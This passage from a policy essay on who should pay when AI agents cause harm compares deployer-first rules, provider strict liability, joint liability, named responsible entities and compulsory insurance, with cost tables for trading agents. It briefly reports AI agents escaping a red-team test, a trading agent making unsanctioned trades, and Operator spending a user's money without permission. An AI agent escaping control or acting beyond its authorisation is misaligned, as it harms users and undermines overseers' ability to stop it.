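Most of the bill's emergency powers apply only to incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", but the Hugging Face attack began in a test. OpenAI could argue that it was exempt, and the government could answer that the test ended when the agents escaped. The published text dates from 13 July, eight days before OpenAI said that the agents were its own, which may explain why the drafters did not address this case.

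TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) points out that a government-ordered shutdown of a model could interrupt the work of businesses that rely on it. The bill partly addresses this by requiring the department to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and milder measures, such as switching customers to an earlier version. But it does not specify who should compensate victims, or businesses that lose money in a shutdown.

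### Five ways to allocate the loss

A duty to keep control therefore has to work alongside a rule about who pays. The five main proposals are to make the deployer pay first, make the model provider strictly liable, make both liable for the whole loss, name one responsible entity in advance, or require insurance. The table applies four of them to the 100 deployments, assuming strict liability and no special arrangements between the parties. It omits the named-entity proposal because the result depends on who is named.

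| Who must pay | Total yearly cost if deployers can pay | Total yearly cost if each deployer is worth $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer | $7 million | $20 million |
| Model provider, with deployers exempt | $10.06 million | $10.06 million |
| Both, jointly and severally | $4.56 million | $10.06 million |
| Deployer, with compulsory insurance | $7 million | $7 million |

### Making the deployer pay first

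A deployer-first rule gets all 100 caps in place if the deployers have money, but gives the provider no direct reason to improve the model. Any three deployers would come out ahead if they paid for the improvement together, but each would rather let the others pay. The provider could instead charge more for a safer model, but only if customers could tell that it was safer.

The main argument for this rule is that the deployer chose the goal, granted access and profits from the result. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026), a white paper from a Stanford legal centre, supports attributing an agent's conduct to the people behind it. It argues that courts can treat an agent's conduct as intentional without deciding whether the agent has a mind. Courts already convict companies, which have no minds, of crimes that require intent. Gervais and Nay call the agent a "phantom" because it acts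 but cannot bear responsibility.

Gervais and Nay would have courts look at five factors:

- how much the agent decided for itself;
- whether it kept pursuing its goal when it met obstacles;
- whether its makers designed it to win people's trust;
- how hard its behaviour is to explain;
- how risky its setting is.

In 50 trials that tested the second factor, the agents' approaches failed one after another, but the agents never drifted from their original objective, even when they gave up.

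On most of these factors, the trading agent's Sunday trades would probably count as intentional. The agent chose them itself, even its makers might struggle to explain them, and the paper lists finance as a high-risk setting. Treating the trades as intentional could help victims of market manipulation, who otherwise have to find a human with the necessary intent. It would also close the gap at the payroll firm that replaced its clerks with an agent, because a deployer would answer for an agent roughly as it does for an employee.

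But the paper overstates how far existing law goes, since American agency law still treats software as a tool. Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026) stress in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* that the five factors are not yet a recognised legal test. The factors also do not determine which human should pay. Gervais and Nay would divide responsibility among developers, deployers, integrators and users according to what each shaped, which is sensible but does not specify what percentage a judge should assign to each.

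*Acting with AI* (Yao 2026) classifies cases by how the person and the agent worked together, separating those where the agent drifts off on its own from those where someone uses it purely as a tool or plans jointly with it. The Sunday trades look like drift, which weakens the argument that the company should pay because the agent was carrying out the company's plan, but not the argument that the company should have capped the spending.

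A deployer-first rule is hardest to defend when the deployer is a consumer. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes how OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a Washington Post reporter's money on eggs without permission. The reporter had logged it in to a grocery account where his payment details were available. He could have kept the agent out of the account, but then it could not have shopped for him. OpenAI could improve the confirmation step once and protect every user.

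The Future of Life Institute complains that AI developers already use contracts to push liability onto smaller businesses, which have little ability to test or repair a model. Some developers also want legislators to limit their liability. In April 2026 OpenAI backed an Illinois bill, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). The bill would shield developers of the most advanced models from liability for disasters if they had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a disaster includes the death or serious injury of at least 100 people.

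Haykel calls this kind of bargain, immunity in exchange for good governance, a "carrot". It could improve safety if its conditions required precautions that developers would not otherwise take. Publishing a report is a weak condition, because a developer could accurately describe an unsafe practice and still qualify. A developer that was careless but not reckless would then owe nothing for a disaster, and the loss would fall on deployers or victims.

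### Making the model provider strictly liable

The Future of Life Institute's bill takes nearly the opposite approach to Illinois's. A developer would owe compensation if its frontier model caused a catastrophe, however careful the developer had been. The bill sets the threshold at 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion in property damage. It covers only developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations in a training run. If several such developers contributed to a model, each would owe the whole loss and could recover a share from the others. Deployers, cloud companies and users would be exempt under the bill but could still face claims under other laws.

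The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) compares frontier AI to blasting and storing explosives. It argues that victims cannot prove negligence when all the evidence is inside a few laboratories. This argument is strong for disasters, whose victims may be strangers to everyone involved. The bill's threshold excludes ordinary accidents, while the CLAIM Act does not. Even if all 100 trading agents failed on the same day, the $500 million loss would fall below the threshold, and it might not count as property damage.

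If a similar rule applied to the trading agents, the provider would do its $60,000 of work, but exempt deployers would have no reason to buy caps. The total cost would be $10.06 million, more than under a deployer-first rule with solvent deployers. The provider could require customers to have a cap before using the model. Each cap would save it $75,000 in expected liability, so it could pay for the caps itself. Either way, the provider would need to know which customers run trading agents and check whether they have caps in place, which it may be unable to do from outside.

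The bill would also void any contract that makes a deployer reimburse the developer. This protects small businesses from signing away their savings, as the institute intends. But it also means a developer couldn't recover its costs from a customer who recklessly removed a cap. The developer could still charge careful customers less, or stop serving careless ones.

A large provider can be judgment-proof too. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in damage. The worst disasters the institute has in mind could also cause more damage than a developer's assets could cover, and strict liability would then give the developer too little reason to prevent them.

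### Joint and several liability with contribution

The Future of Life Institute's second model bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), would treat frontier models as products and allow joint and several liability throughout the supply chain. The trading example illustrates the argument for this. If courts eventually charge deployers 70% of each loss and the provider 30%, a cap saves each deployer $52,500 a year and costs $20,000 once the provider has done its work. With all 100 caps in place, the provider's work saves the provider $750,000 and costs $60,000. Both therefore take precautions, and the total cost falls to $4.56 million.

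Making the provider cover what the deployer can't pay also helps when deployers are poor. A deployer with $100,000 still has no reason to buy a cap, but the provider now has a reason to insist on one or refuse the customer. Shavell recommends extending liability in this way to other parties that have money and can control whoever might cause the harm.

The second condition matters because threatening the holder of 0.1% of bZx's votes with a $55 million debt would not have made the developer's keys any safer. Among the trading agent's parties, joint liability makes most sense for the company and the model provider. It would be harder to justify for the cloud business. A provider afraid of owing damages its poorest customers couldn't pay might refuse to serve start-ups.

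### One named entity, as for self-driving cars

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* avoids some of these arguments by requiring someone to be named in advance. The government may authorise a self-driving car only under rules that ensure it always has an "authorised self-driving entity". This entity, typically the manufacturer or software developer, must ensure that the car continues to drive safely and legally. It must be of good repute and have the money and competence to do the job. A public register would record its name, and an authorisation would take effect only once it was registered.

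If a car can travel with nobody in charge, the Act also allows for a separate licensed operator to detect and deal with problems during the journey. The manufacturer and the operator correspond roughly to a model provider and a deployer. Splitting responsibility by task seems better than giving it all to one company, since a manufacturer cannot watch every journey and an operator cannot rewrite the software.

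An entity in this system would find it difficult to destroy the key, because it has to keep the car safe for as long as the authorisation lasts, and in practice that means being able to update the car. If the car commits a traffic offence, the government can suspend the authorisation without the entity's agreement. The Act also has a backup procedure for cases where the entity no longer exists, a problem that regulators of long-running agents would face too.

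The Act assigns safety duties, while an earlier law from 2018 governs compensation for victims. Under the 2018 law, the insurer pays for injuries that a self-driving car causes, then tries to recover the money from whoever was at fault. Victims therefore do not have to work out whether the sensor, the software or the operator failed.

Most of the 2024 Act's rules are not yet in force, including its protection for the person in the driver's seat. Jones Day (2026) reports that the government expects the full system to start from late 2027, with earlier rules for passenger pilot schemes. So there is no evidence yet that naming a responsible entity makes cars safer.

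Under the Act's approach, the small software firm or the model provider could be the trading agent's responsible entity, and the company its operator. A deployer with only $100,000 might fail the financial test. Enforcement is the greater difficulty, because police can stop an unauthorised car, but anyone can start an agent on a rented server in another country. As with the proposed registers of blockchain agents, much would depend on whether banks and exchanges refused to deal with unregistered agents.

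### Compulsory insurance

A deployer worth $100,000 would not buy insurance voluntarily. With a cap in place, a fair premium for full cover would be $50,000 a year, but without insurance the deployer expects to lose only $4,000. Most of the premium would protect victims rather than the deployer. If insurance is compulsory, the deployer has to pay $200,000 for cover without a cap, or $70,000 for a cap and the cheaper cover together. It either buys the cap or decides that the agent isn't worth running.

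This depends on the insurer knowing whether the deployer uses the cap. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, found that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and to weaken care when they can't. An insurer that couldn't check for the cap would have to charge every deployer the same premium, so a deployer could save $20,000 by going without the cap.

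An insurer can easily check whether a smart-contract wallet has a spending cap or a pause key, because anyone can read the contract on the blockchain. Checking whether someone monitors the agent on weekends is much harder. If a pause key halves the expected harm from an agent without a cap, a fair premium falls from $200,000 to $100,000, which gives the deployer a good reason to keep the key.

Insurers also face the risk of many agents failing together. With caps in place, 100 independent agents would produce about four claims of $1.25 million each in an average year. If all 100 ran on the same model and a bad update affected every one, the insurer would owe $125 million at once. It would need large reserves for this and would charge for them. If the insurer could recover money from the model provider, it would have a cheaper way to cover the loss, and the provider would have a reason to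 do its $60,000 of work.

A legislature could instead require deployers to have enough assets to pay for the worst accident, or to post a deposit. Shavell objects that minimum-asset rules exclude too many people. A deployer that can pay $70,000 a year for a cap and insurance covers the full expected cost of its agent, but few such deployers have $5 million.

Gervais and Nay support compulsory insurance too, along with pooled compensation funds. Haykel calls such funds a "net" because they pay victims quickly, without anyone having to decide who was at fault. But if every deployer pays the same amount into the fund, a deployer can't lower its payment by being careful.

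### Whether liability has made other industries safer

These calculations assume that companies respond to expected costs. Evidence from other industries suggests that they often do, although most studies measure accidents rather than spending on safety.

Workers' compensation is probably the best example of liability improving safety. American employers pay for injuries at work whether or not they were careless, and many pay higher insurance premiums if their safety record is poor. The economists Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi estimated around 1990 that deaths at work would be between a fifth and a third higher without this system.

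The evidence on drivers is more mixed. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004) compared American states from 1970 to 1998 and found that laws limiting injured people's right to sue drivers increased traffic deaths by about 6%. They also found that deaths rose when more drivers had insurance, as Shavell's theory predicts if insurers cannot see how carefully people drive. A RAND study by David Loughran (2001) found no clear effect from the same kind of law.

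Insurance worked better for underground fuel tanks, which an insurer can inspect. Michigan used to pay for cleaning up leaks through a state fund, but in the 1990s it made tank owners rely on private insurers, who charged more for old and leak-prone tanks. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White (2011) found that the change reduced leaks by more than 20%, largely because owners closed or replaced their worst tanks. This is a good argument for insuring agents at prices that reflect the precautions taken, and it suggests caution about a compensation fund that charges everyone alike. But a tank's age is a much simpler guide to risk than anything an insurer can yet measure about an agent, whose behaviour may change with the next update.

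Companies can also respond to liability by avoiding it. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins (1990) studied industries that expose workers to hazardous substances and estimated that attempts to escape liability had increased the number of small American companies by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. A large firm could leave the dangerous work to a small one with few assets. The owner of 100 trading agents could do the same by putting each agent in its own subsidiary with $100,000, unless the law required insurance or let victims collect from the parent company.
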